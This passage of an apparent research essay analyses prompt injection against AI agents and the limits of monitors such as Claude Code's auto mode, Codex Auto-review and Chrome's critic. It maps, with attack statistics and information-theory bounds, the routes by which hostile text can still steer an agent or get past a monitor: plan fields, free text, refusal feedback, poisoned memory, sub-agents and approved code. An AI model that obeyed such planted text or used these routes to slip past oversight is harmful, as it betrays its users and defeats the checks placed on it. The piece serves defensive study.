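| Browser, September | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

In the browser tests, auto mode cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from about 400 to one, so it clearly works against these attacks. Auto mode combines the classifier with probes, which scan tool results for planted instructions before the agent acts on them and add a warning when they find something suspicious. Because the probes read the untrusted text, auto mode as a whole is not blind. Both parts were on during the tests, so the results do not show how many attacks each one stopped.

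In other tests in the July system card, Anthropic added only the probes to Opus 4.8. The attack success rate fell from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding tasks and from 7.14% to 5.11% in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. If the probes did no better in the browser, the classifier must have stopped many of the attacks there. The attacks and environments were different, though, so this is only suggestive.

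The September system card also describes a stronger automated attacker, built by the security company Gray Swan for coding environments. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 without the probes and 18.21% with them. With 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, more than 1,400 attacks succeeded despite the probes. These attacks would have tested the classifier well, but Anthropic reports results only with and without the probes. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on, and Anthropic notes that real attackers would usually lack this advantage.

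The September browser attacks, like those from Trajectory Labs, were developed against Opus 4.7. Testers then ran them on newer models without adapting them to auto mode. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security". This warning applies especially to a blind monitor, because an attacker who knew about the monitor would try to get the planner to propose something it would approve.

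Trajectory Labs counted irreversible harm, so the scoring also leaves out a form of influence that a blind monitor is poorly placed to stop. If hostile text had persuaded an agent to book one suitable Lisbon hotel over another, the booking would not have matched any of the harms that Anthropic lists, and Trajectory Labs would presumably have scored the attack as a failure. A system could therefore show no successful attacks on such a test even if attackers had determined many of its choices.

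### The comparison with Codex

Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and 5.83% of them succeeded with Auto-review on. OpenAI says Auto-review reads tool outputs, so it is a sighted monitor. The test does not show that Anthropic's blind monitor outperformed it.

The planners differed greatly even without a monitor. In Codex's Full Access mode, which has no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 0.09% for the Claude models without safeguards. Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode could have prevented at most a handful, because so few attacks succeeded without it.

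Auto-review also examines fewer actions. Codex runs inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and the reviewer considers only requests that need approval, such as those to go beyond these limits. Whether a call to an outside tool needs approval depends on how the tool is labelled and configured. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, so some of the successful attacks may never have reached the reviewer. Some of the improvement may also come from the sandbox, because Full Access mode removes both the sandbox and the reviewer. Shortly before Anthropic published the results, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic notes could change them.

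A fair comparison would use one planner and one set of attacks and vary only what the monitor reads. Anthropic's March comparison came close, but it tested overeager actions and included no hostile text.

OpenAI's own figures for Auto-review, from April 2026, look good (Trębacz et al.). The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in real internal traffic. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside parties. The catch rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2% when other attacks, such as deleting or tampering with data, were included. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because the harm was not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed with that judgment.

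These rates seem to favour the sighted monitor when compared with Anthropic's miss rates of 17% on overeager actions and 5.7% on exfiltration. But Anthropic tested on real overeager actions while OpenAI used synthetic ones, and each company made its own exfiltration cases. The monitors also ran on different models, and OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user wanted.

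MonitoringBench, a fixed set of test cases for monitors, could allow a more direct comparison between Auto-review and auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the sessions in the benchmark's hard version. Apollo Research says it also used MonitoringBench in its work on auto mode, but gives no score in its account.

### Chrome's critic and the limits of the promise

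Google's announcement of Chrome's critic contains no error rates, but Parker explains how Google tests the agent's defences. An automated system builds malicious websites in an isolated environment, starting from attacks that security researchers have written and using language models to vary them. Google prioritises attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm. Its engineers track how often the attacks succeed to see whether each change to Chrome makes the agent safer.

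Google therefore has a success rate for the defences as a whole, but did not disclose it in the announcement. That rate would not show how much the critic contributes, because Chrome also uses a prompt injection classifier, limits on which sites the agent can use, and requests for the user's confirmation. To isolate the critic's effect, Google would have to run the same attacks with it switched off. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

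Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, reported a working attack on Claude Code's auto mode, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Willison does not class the attack as ordinary prompt injection.

Such a report is consistent with what Anthropic has promised. Anthropic said in its August announcement that auto mode reduces risk for most users but "does not eliminate risk", because it relies on classifiers. OpenAI likewise says that Auto-review is not a deterministic guarantee.

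Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Its study found that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the testers were answering a stream of routine prompts, so the figure may not apply to careful review. In March, Anthropic had already described auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully examine every action.

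## By what routes can the hidden text still get through?

Finding influence that is too subtle for tests of blind monitors to measure requires listing every path from the untrusted text to the agent's actions. Operating-system researchers made such lists in the 1970s for programs that might leak secrets, and most of the paths they found have a counterpart in an AI agent.

### Lampson's confinement problem

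*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data. The customer can stop the service from opening other files, but the service has to read the data it works on and might pass that data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can't leak the data.

Some of the escape routes are obvious. The service could keep the data until its owner next called it, write them to a file that the owner can read, or send a message to a program that the owner controls. Other routes are less direct. If the system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, the service can signal a message by opening and closing a file, while the owner's program repeatedly checks whether the file is free. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and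 the owner can read the message from changes in speed. Other programs would interfere with this signal, but a suitable code would still get the message through as long as the service had any effect on speed.

The bill for the service was harder to block, because the service's owner has to get a copy. A dishonest service could encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

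Lampson sorted the routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are paths meant to carry information, such as the bill. Covert channels are paths that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load on the computer.

To block these routes, a confined program must keep no memory between calls. Under a rule of total isolation, it also may not call any other program. That would be enough, but Lampson thought it quite impractical, since even a routine request to the operating system counts as a call. The milder transitivity rule lets the confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too.

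For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into them. For instance, the customer would decide the amount of the bill, and the service could turn down the job if it disagreed. Lampson also proposed enforcement, a rule that the operating system must make the program's behaviour match the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing the program down. Because this could use a lot of computing resources, a customer who could tolerate a small leak might prefer to limit how much a covert channel can carry.

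Lipner (1975), in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, examined what confinement would involve in practice. Formal rules about which programs may write where could deal with storage channels. Each program could also have a virtual clock that advances only with its own activity, to stop programs from signalling through timing, although users also have clocks outside the computer. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner concluded that a system could close its storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones carried an "unreasonable performance penalty".

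### From secrets getting out to influence getting in

A blind monitor is meant to keep hostile influence out, while Lampson worried about secrets leaking. The same analysis covers both problems, as the National Computer Security Center's guide shows with its example of a tampered accounting program. The guide considers it impractical to bring every application that might contain a Trojan horse (concealed malicious code) into the trusted core of the system, so the analysis has to look for illicit ways into a protected program as well as out of it.

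In an agent, the planner corresponds to Lampson's service. It has read the hostile text, just as the service has read the private data. It can pass the text's influence on to the monitor, the tools that act for the user, other agents, later sessions and the user.

The agent's problem is harder than Lampson's in one respect. Lampson noted that a service can injure its customer by leaking data or by not performing as advertised, but he dealt only with leaks. Poor performance seemed to have no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, and it at least left the customer with incorrect output as evidence. Steering is a form of poor performance that often leaves no such evidence, because the user who ordered a room at a suitable hotel still gets one.

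The problem is easier in another respect, because a covert signal works only if the receiver responds to it. Unlike a Trojan horse, an honest monitor has no code agreed in advance with a hotel owner. If the planner waits seven seconds instead of four before proposing a booking, the delay can't change the verdict unless the monitor receives the timing and takes it into account. Covert channels therefore matter less for influencing a monitor than for sending stolen data to an outsider who knows what to look for.

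### What the plan contains

Hidden text can get through in the plan itself, which the planner is allowed to send to the monitor. A booking call has fields for the hotel, the dates and the price, and hostile text that influences the planner can influence any field the user has left open. Other calls have fields that can hold far more information, such as a web address or a file name, which can contain almost any text. Designers can narrow this route by accepting only values from a fixed list or by comparing values with what the user typed.

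Free text is an even wider route. If the booking form has a box for special requests and the planner fills it with a sentence from a listing, the monitor reads untrusted text. Claude Code can strip out the agent's prose, but no system can remove the body of an email if the monitor has to judge that email. Limiting the planner to set phrases would make a booking form safer, but would be useless for answering a letter.

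Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, apply the idea of fixed forms to a proposed operating system. Agents cannot open files or network connections themselves. They submit structured requests, which trusted software checks and carries out. Even so, Zhao and colleagues list four remaining channels. An agent could send information through the timing of its calls, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a call at all, or which of several legitimate summaries, wordings or orders it chooses.

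To narrow these channels, Zhao and colleagues would release requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes, restrict sensitive outputs to templates and limit the rate of calls. They expect these measures to make the channels narrow enough to model and watch, but not to eliminate them. AgenticOS is a conceptual design, so there are no measurements of how narrow the channels would become. Zhao and colleagues are concerned with leaks, but a planner that selects among legitimate outputs can also benefit the cheating hotel in Lisbon.

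The planner's words can also reach the monitor through the user. Suppose the planner recommends the cheating hotel, and the user replies with an instruction to book that hotel by name. The blind monitor now has a genuine user message that supports the booking. Even a strict monitor that treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised would have to approve it. The user can block this route by looking at the other hotels before replying, but then the user is doing some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

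### Whether, how often and when the agent acts

A monitor can block a plan but cannot make the planner propose one. For example, a user may ask an agent to cancel a reservation by Friday if a cheaper room turns up. Hostile text may lead the planner to do nothing, and the monitor then has no plan to judge. Formal guarantees can have a similar gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) sets out a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof of "termination-insensitive" noninterference, which does not cover whether a run finishes. Ordinary software outside the monitor can catch omissions by storing the user's deadline and raising an alert if nothing has happened by then.

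The number of actions can also carry information, whatever the actions contain. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975) discusses a security rule that gave each new file the classification of the most secret file its creator had read. The rule protected the files' contents, but if other programs could still detect that the files existed, a program could send a ten-bit number by creating that many files. The hotel agent could do the same with the number of searches it runs or enquiries it sends. A quota limits how much information can be sent this way, as well as the harm from a long series of small actions, each of which a monitor would approve.

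Order matters most when somebody reads the results in sequence. An agent that shows the user a shortlist can put the cheating hotel at the top, and sorting the list by price stops the planner from choosing the order. Order may also affect a monitor that remembers earlier steps, because it judges each new action in light of previous ones.

Timing is the textbook covert channel, but designers can largely keep it from a blind monitor by leaving timestamps out of the monitor's input. Timing can still affect what the user gets, because room prices change and text that delays a booking may make it more expensive. With fixed time windows like those Zhao and colleagues propose, the planner could still choose the window, though not the exact moment.

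### What a refusal gives away

When a monitor blocks a plan, the planner learns that the plan is outside the accept set, and often learns why. Chrome's critic sends feedback after a veto. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a permission checker for programming agents that also tells the model why it refused. An honest planner needs this information to correct mistakes, but it also helps a planner misled by hostile text, because a series of refusals shows roughly what the accept set contains.

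*Causality Laundering* (2026) treats the feedback from a refusal as a leak in itself. A refusal can reveal private facts when the monitor's verdict depends on them. For example, if the monitor has access to the user's confidential spending limit and rejects a room at 140 euros as too expensive, the planner can infer that the limit is below 140 euros and may pass this on to a hotel.

Refusals that give no reason would make this route harder to use, but honest planners would waste more attempts. A cap on attempts helps whether or not refusals give reasons. Claude Code's limit on denials, for example, also restricts how much the planner can learn about the monitor.

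### Text that returns from memory

Many agents are designed to keep memory, which breaks Lampson's rule against it. They save notes about the user, write files and schedule jobs, so text that an agent reads on Monday can affect what it does on Friday. By then, the text may no longer look like something a stranger wrote.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines this problem in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer. In the main example, a stranger recommends a daily "health check" by email and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email. Days later, the owner asks it to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that reports to the stranger's address. OpenClaw allows only the owner to schedule jobs, but it treats this job as the owner's because the owner asked for a health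 check.

To see whether a warning would help, Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed reasoning model the saved note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model proposed a valid job with the attacker's address in it. In a two-stage version, the attack succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. These are small probes, and Maloyan and Namiot leave proper measurement to a later study. They also tested the planner without a separate monitor. A blind monitor might reject a plan that sends reports to an unfamiliar address, but it would have little other evidence of an attack. It would see a genuine request for a health check and a plan that sets one up, with no sign of who supplied the address.

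Maloyan and Namiot propose a defence that labels each saved item with its source. Anything the agent derives from several items inherits all their labels. The planner's own tool calls inherit labels too, so rewording a stranger's text does not remove its label. A gate, which is software outside the model, blocks any consequential action with an untrusted source in its history unless the owner approves that exact action through a separate device. Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate works under seven assumptions about the system around it. Their test software covers five of the ten checkpoints the design requires, and nobody has yet tested the gate against attackers who adapt to it.

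Such a gate would stop the poisoned health check, but it would also hold every hotel booking until the owner approved it, because the planner always reads strangers' listings first. MITRE's less strict integrity policy had much the same difficulty. Frequent approval requests would also bring back the problem of users approving nearly everything.

Starting every task with an empty memory is simpler and follows Lampson's rule directly, but the agent would then forget that its user is allergic to feathers.

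### Work that the planner hands on

When a planner delegates to a sub-agent, the planner's instruction can be mistaken for a user's request and so change the accept set. Lampson's transitivity rule suggests preventing this by restricting any untrusted sub-agent at least as much as the planner that called it.

CapScope applies a version of this rule. Before the agent opens any file, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which permissions the task will need. Ordinary software then limits the agent to those permissions, gives each sub-agent a share of them, and checks every call against the permissions of the sub-agent that made it. CapScope is therefore close to a blind monitor, although it works by fixed rules and sees file names, which an outsider may have chosen.

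Bouras and colleagues describe a project in which a planted test prints a false notice telling the agent to replace a security key. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the notice but has no permission to edit source code, so CapScope blocks the edit. A single policy for the whole task could not block the edit, because another sub-agent needs to edit source code to make the repair.

Bouras and colleagues combined five repair tasks with five places to plant an instruction, and ran each combination three times under each of four permission systems, for 75 runs per system. The planted instruction took effect in 3 runs under CapScope and in 33 to 47 under each of the other three. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72. CapScope therefore reduced usefulness only slightly, at least on these five tasks in one programming language.

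The separation is incomplete because sub-agents report back to the planner. If the test-runner repeats the false notice in its report and the planner believes it, the planner can ask the sub-agent with editing rights to make the change. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can misuse any permission its reader legitimately holds.

An approved command can also run untrusted code. A monitor may see only the word "pytest", the name of a common testing tool, and approve it as harmless. But pytest loads and runs code from the project, which a stranger may have written and the monitor hasn't seen. Similarly, a hotel site's own code determines what a click on its "Book" button does.

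A blind monitor can't inspect that content and stay blind. Bouras and colleagues therefore consider a sandbox necessary alongside CapScope, to limit what an approved command can reach. Ordinary software could also check that the code is identical to a version the user has already reviewed. For hotels, the designer could replace the website with a booking interface that accepts a hotel number and dates and does nothing else.

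### A shared resource matrix for the hotel agent

Routes are easy to overlook when considered one at a time. Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, a method from the early 1980s, makes the search more systematic. It starts from the idea that any resource two programs share can become a channel between them. According to Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, there is a channel between two processes if one gets a different result because of what the other did.

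In Purdue University's presentation of the method, the matrix has a row for each resource and a column for each operation, and the analyst marks whether the operation can read or modify the resource. For an agent, it is more convenient to list who can write and who can read each item. The table does this for a hotel agent that can also save notes and use sub-agents.

| Item | Who can write it | Who can read it | What closes or narrows the route |
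|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel listings | Hotel owners | Planner | Hiding them from the planner, which ends the search |
| User's messages | User | Planner, monitor | Counting only messages from before the agent read the listings |
| Hotel, dates and price in the booking call | Planner | Monitor, booking site | Values that the user has fixed; lists of permitted values |
| Special-requests box | Planner | Monitor, booking site | Set phrases, or no box |
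| Recommendation to the user | Planner | User | Showing the alternatives, sorted by a fixed rule |
| Number and order of calls | Planner | Monitor, booking site | Quotas; a fixed sequence; alerts for missing actions |
| Time of each call | Planner | Booking site; monitor, if it gets timestamps | Fixed time windows; no timestamps |
| Verdict and reasons | Monitor | Planner | Refusals without reasons; a cap on attempts |
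| Saved notes | Planner | Planner in later sessions | No memory; source labels |
| Instructions to sub-agents | Planner | Sub-agents, monitor | Passing on the user's own request; narrower permissions |
| Code behind the "Book" button | Site owner | Browser | A fixed booking interface; a sandbox |

The next step is to add indirect reads. The monitor doesn't read the listings directly, but it reads the booking call, which is written by a planner that does, so the monitor is an indirect reader of the listings. Repeating this step makes every reader in the table an indirect reader of the listings. Even the user's messages may be influenced by the listings, because the user may have written some of them after reading the planner's recommendation.

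An indirect read isn't necessarily harmful. The monitor receives only the information about the listings that the booking call contains, which may be just a hotel's name. The matrix shows where influence could travel, and the analyst has to decide which paths matter.

The National Computer Security Center's guide sorts paths into four kinds: legal channels, paths that carry nothing useful, paths that connect a process only to itself, and potential covert channels. The analyst can ignore a legal channel, which the guide calls "of no consequence". This makes sense for secrecy, because there is no point in looking for hidden signals between two programs that are allowed to communicate openly.

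For the hotel agent, the same advice would dismiss the most important row. The user wants the planner to choose a hotel from the listings, so the path from the listings to the booking call is allowed. The hotel owner's hostile instruction takes the same path as the facts about rooms and prices, and ends up in the same field.

A matrix is also only as complete as the information behind it. Analysts used reference manuals to build a matrix for Xenix, a version of the Unix operating system, and the guide compares it with an automated analysis of the source code. For one of the three variables compared, the analysts had missed about half of the relevant operations because they relied on the manuals. An outsider who built a matrix for Chrome's critic from Google's blog posts would probably miss some too.

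### Why the plan stays open

Suppose engineers deal with everything in the table except the choice of hotel. The agent works within a quota and a fixed time window. It keeps no notes, has no sub-agents, writes no free text, and books through an interface that accepts only a hotel number and dates. It reads the 40 listings, including the hostile one, and submits a single call, which can still book the cheating hotel.

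Lipner expected that closing legitimate channels would take little sacrifice and closing covert ones would take a lot. For this agent, the reverse is nearly true. Delaying a booking by a minute barely inconveniences the user, whereas slowing every program on a shared computer in the 1970s was a heavy burden on its users. The plan is harder to standardise than Lampson's bill, because the plan is what the user wants from the planner. The bill was a by-product of the service, so the customer could standardise it without losing any of the work.

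Masking would close this route. The user would specify the hotel, the dates and the price, and the monitor would reject any call that differed. The listings could then affect the booking only by leading the planner not to make one. But the user would first have to read the listings and choose a hotel, which would leave the planner only the task of submitting the booking.

Lampson's discussion of bills suggests a compromise in which the vendor publishes the rules for calculating a bill and a trusted intermediary works out the amount automatically. Similarly, a user could ask for the cheapest available room within a kilometre of the station, and ordinary software could pick it from a table of prices and locations. Hostile instructions in a hotel's description would have no effect, because no language model would read the description to make the choice. A hotel could still lie about its location,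 but checking the location against a trusted map would expose the lie.

This works when the user can state the rule in advance and the facts it depends on are available in a form software can check. People often turn to an agent because they cannot state the rule. A user who wants somewhere quiet with a bit of character needs the planner to read what hotels and their guests have written and form a judgement. The Lisbon user has masked the city and the maximum price, which rules out 24 of the 40 hotels. To mask the rest of the decision, the user would have to choose among the other 16 without the agent's help.

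## How many bits of influence remain, and do few bits mean little harm?

When a user leaves the choice among 16 hotels to an agent, a hostile listing can influence that choice without giving the monitor any reason to object. Information theory can measure this influence in bits, which helps in comparing designs, and the US government once set limits on covert channels in the same units. But a hotel owner needs very little information to win one booking, so a small number of bits doesn't necessarily mean little harm.

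### Counting the choices that remain

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 16 hotels takes four such questions, and each answer halves the list. In general, picking one of N possibilities takes log2(N) bits.

A channel is anything that turns an input into an output. Its capacity is the most information, in bits per use, that a sender can get through it reliably. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, gives the formula for a channel without noise: if the receiver can tell M outputs apart, the capacity is log2(M). Noise lowers it. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, measure the information that gets through a noisy channel as

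I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the receiver's average uncertainty about the input beforehand and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left after seeing the output. The capacity is the largest value of I(X;Y) that the sender can reach by changing how often each input goes in.

For steering, the sender is the person who wrote the hostile text, and the output is what the agent ends up doing. The agent either carries out one of the plans in the accept set, A(q), or carries out none, because the monitor refused or the planner proposed nothing. If |A(q)| is the number of plans in the set, then

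capacity of one decision ≤ log2(|A(q)| + 1) bits.

The formula gives the maximum influence that hostile text can have. A planner that usually ignores such text acts as a noisy channel, so the text has much less influence than that.

For 16 hotels the ceiling is log2(17), or 4.1 bits. If the user would also accept any of three arrival dates, there are 48 possible bookings and the ceiling rises to 5.6 bits. A 200-character box for special requests can add up to about 1,300 bits, because a standard English keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so each character can carry log2(95), or 6.6 bits.

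| What the planner can choose | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 16 | 4.0 |
| Arrival date | 3 | 1.6 |
| Minute of the booking, within one hour | 60 | 5.9 |
| Order of a five-hotel shortlist | 120 | 6.9 |
| Note of 200 printable characters | 95^200 | 1,314 |

The note can carry about 70 times as much information as the other four rows together. If the monitor accepted only ordinary English, the note would carry much less, because English is predictable. At one bit per character, a common rough estimate, it would still carry 200 bits. A designer who wants to reduce these numbers should therefore deal with free text before timing.

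For programming agents, the upper limit on influence is too high to be much use. A 1,000-character script can carry up to 6,600 bits, and nobody can list all the scripts a language model would approve.

Bits also add up over a task. If every decision has an accept set of the same size, K decisions can carry at most K × log2(|A(q)| + 1) bits, so a tour with five hotel bookings can carry up to 28 bits. The exact maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sequences of decisions the monitor would approve, which is smaller when early choices restrict later ones.

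Retries add a few more bits of influence if anyone can see them. Under Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row, a booking can follow zero, one or two denials. With 48 possible bookings, plus the case where nothing is booked, that makes 3 × 48 + 1, or 145, outcomes, which raises the ceiling from 5.6 to 7.2 bits. Without a cap on attempts, the number of denials could carry any amount of information, though slowly.

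### Designs that cap the channel

Free text is the widest route, so one approach is to ban it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits the agent into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model, which never sees that text, chooses the actions. The quarantined model may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list of phrases the designer has vetted. It can pass several values at once, but the designer keeps the count small so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

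Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent in this way. The shopping agent's quarantined model turns each customer review into two whole numbers, a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product and a score for how relevant it is. Prompt injection attacks on the three agents stopped working altogether, and the agents could still do useful work with the information they received.

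A score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits, while a review of 500 characters could carry over 3,000. The score's range matters as well as its type. A whole number with no limits on its value, stored in the usual 64 bits, can carry 64 bits of information, which is more than enough to identify any hotel in the world.

The design doesn't prevent steering, though. Jacob and colleagues argue that an attack on the quarantined model does no harm overall, because that model has no control over which action the agent takes. But the privileged model relies on its scores. If hostile text gets the quarantined model to give a bad product 10 out of 10, the privileged model may well buy it. Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that use false or misleading data from their threat model, so their result shows that instructions can't get through but doesn't rule out other kinds of influence.

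Metere sets the limit at the other end of the agent, where tool calls leave the model. Software outside the model matches each call to one of a declared set of capabilities, such as reading a file or sending a network request, or denies it. If D is the set of capabilities, each call has |D| + 1 possible outcomes, including denial, and can carry at most log2(|D| + 1) bits. This is the accept-set formula with capabilities in place of plans. The bound rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can never increase the information it carries about its source, so no later step can recover what the matching removed.

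With ten capabilities, a call can carry 3.5 bits, and there are about 214 million possible sequences of eight calls. A computer can check every one, which is the main practical benefit of the bound.

However, the formula counts only the kind of call. A network request also has an address and a body, and any information the software lets through in them must be added to the total. By this count, a hotel agent whose only capability is "make a booking" would have a ceiling of one bit per call, but the call could name any of the 16 hotels.

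The bound in *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. The system puts gates between the models in a team of agents, and at the points where user input, tool results and stored memories come in. Each gate compares the text, sentence by sentence, with 20 known attack phrases. It blocks text that is very similar to one of them, cuts moderately similar text to its first two sentences, and passes all other text unchanged. Because there are only three options, the gate's decision can carry at most log2(3), or about 1.6, bits about the text. But when the gate passes the text, the next model receives all the information in it.

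The test results are consistent with this. Hossain and colleagues ran more than 5,700 trials on five models. The gates blocked all 30 attacks hidden in tool outputs on every model, although at most two of the 30 had succeeded on any model without the gates. The gates cut the success rate of attack instructions in the user's prompt from 80% to 3% on one open model and from 77% to 10% on another. When attackers reworded these instructions, the gates made almost no difference, and 57% to 67% of attacks succeeded on the three models tested.

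A different kind of cap tracks the bits an agent sends out over time. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a steady rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden data a message could hold and deducts that amount from the allowance. Each character of base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, can hold 6 bits, so 100 characters would use up an allowance of, for example, 600 bits. If the allowance refilled at 10 bits a minute, it would take an hour to recover. Once the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

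The same monitor rewrites messages to destroy hidden data, for instance by removing invisible characters and standardising the order of fields. Metere tested it with 15 working methods of hiding data in text, images and sound. The measured capacity fell to zero for every method except one, which used the average brightness of images. The monitor could limit that method's capacity but could not eliminate it without ruining the pictures. The monitor's designer chose the 15 methods, so others may still work. Metere also concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

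Neither the allowance nor the rewriting would help much with the choice of hotel. Rewording a booking call has to leave the hotel's name intact. An allowance of fewer than four bits per booking would prevent the planner from choosing freely among 16 hotels, even if none of the listings were hostile.

### Choices carry information more reliably than timing does

The ceilings above assume that no information is lost. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much is lost, though it studies secrets leaking out of an agent rather than text steering one. A website offers an agent several things to read, and the site's owner tries to work out from the agent's behaviour what its user wants to know.

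In the main comparison, the user's interest matched one of four topics, and the agent could reveal it through six kinds of behaviour. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| Behaviour | Trials with a visible signal | Correct readings of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent requests | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether it requests a page | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| How many requests it makes | 90.2% | 73.5% |
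| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much data it fetches | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| When it makes the request | 87.3% | 58.6% |

Identifying one of four equally likely topics takes two bits. If the wrong readings are spread evenly over the other three topics, the agent's choice of page conveys about 1.6 bits whenever there is a signal, and its timing conveys about 0.4. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary disturbances. Network delays blur the timing, and agents often reorder or combine requests, but an agent chooses a page for its content.

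They then combined many such observations to reconstruct what users had asked. The reconstructions scored 0.89 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right concepts and avoiding wrong ones. Four existing defences for agents lowered the score by less than 0.03. Those defences had nothing to detect, because the agent had sent no sensitive text and had done nothing outside its task.

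These percentages don't apply directly to steering, where the noise comes mainly from planners that ignore hostile instructions. The ranking probably still applies. An agent chooses its actions carefully but not their timing, so the plan's content is likely to be the most reliable channel in both directions.

Liang and colleagues found a countermeasure that lowered the score to 0.39. The agent fetches a fixed number of pages, chosen without regard to the user's private information, then makes its real selection on its own computer, where the website can't see it. There is no good equivalent for bookings, because the agent can't reasonably book all 16 hotels to hide its choice.

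### The official limits

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense had to decide how fast a leak could be before it mattered. Its criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which sets out three rates:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device produced output.
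- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most applications, since narrowing it further could slow the system down a lot.
- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide, part of the *Rainbow Books* series, bases a policy on these rates. Under this policy, designers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where they can, reduce those that remain to 1 bit per second or less, audit any above 0.1 bits per second, and ignore any below that rate.

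An agent that makes one booking a minute, choosing among 16 hotels and three dates, gives an attacker a channel of 5.6 bits per minute, or 0.094 bits per second. That is below all three rates, so the 1993 policy would not require anyone to audit it, although the attacker could determine the hotel and date of every booking. Counting visible refusals as well would raise the rate to 0.12 bits per second, just over the lowest of the three. With the special-requests box, the rate would be about 22 bits per second, which is too fast to be acceptable but still not "high".

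The guide acknowledges that 0.1 and 1 "are not justified based on any specific policy" and recommends setting limits according to what an attacker could do with the information. One of its examples is a system that holds up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. An attacker using a channel of 10,000 bits per second would need around 200 seconds per image and could take less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour, which the guide considers negligible. The other example is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak it in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

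Both examples concern secrets, which have a length. A nine-digit passport number takes 30 bits, so an agent that could signal only through its choice of hotel and date would have to make six bookings to reveal it. A user would probably notice that, so limiting the bits protects the passport number reasonably well. To cause a harmful decision, however, an attacker needs only enough bits to pick it out from the alternatives.

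### When a short message is enough

Moskowitz and Kang objected to relying on capacity even for secrets. Capacity is the rate a channel can sustain over a long time, and an attacker with a short message doesn't need a long time. They imagine a channel in which the first bit takes one clock tick, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2^n − 1), falls towards zero as the message gets longer. The channel therefore has zero capacity, but an attacker can still send four bits through it without error in 15 ticks.

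Four bits is also what it takes to name one hotel out of 16.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The designer specifies how long a message the system may leak, how quickly, and how accurately. For a short and very sensitive message, the designer would set strict limits on all three. Applied to steering, the criterion might be that no outsider should be able to control four bits of a booking within one session with better than, say, 30% reliability. This is closer to what a user cares about than a rate in bits per second.

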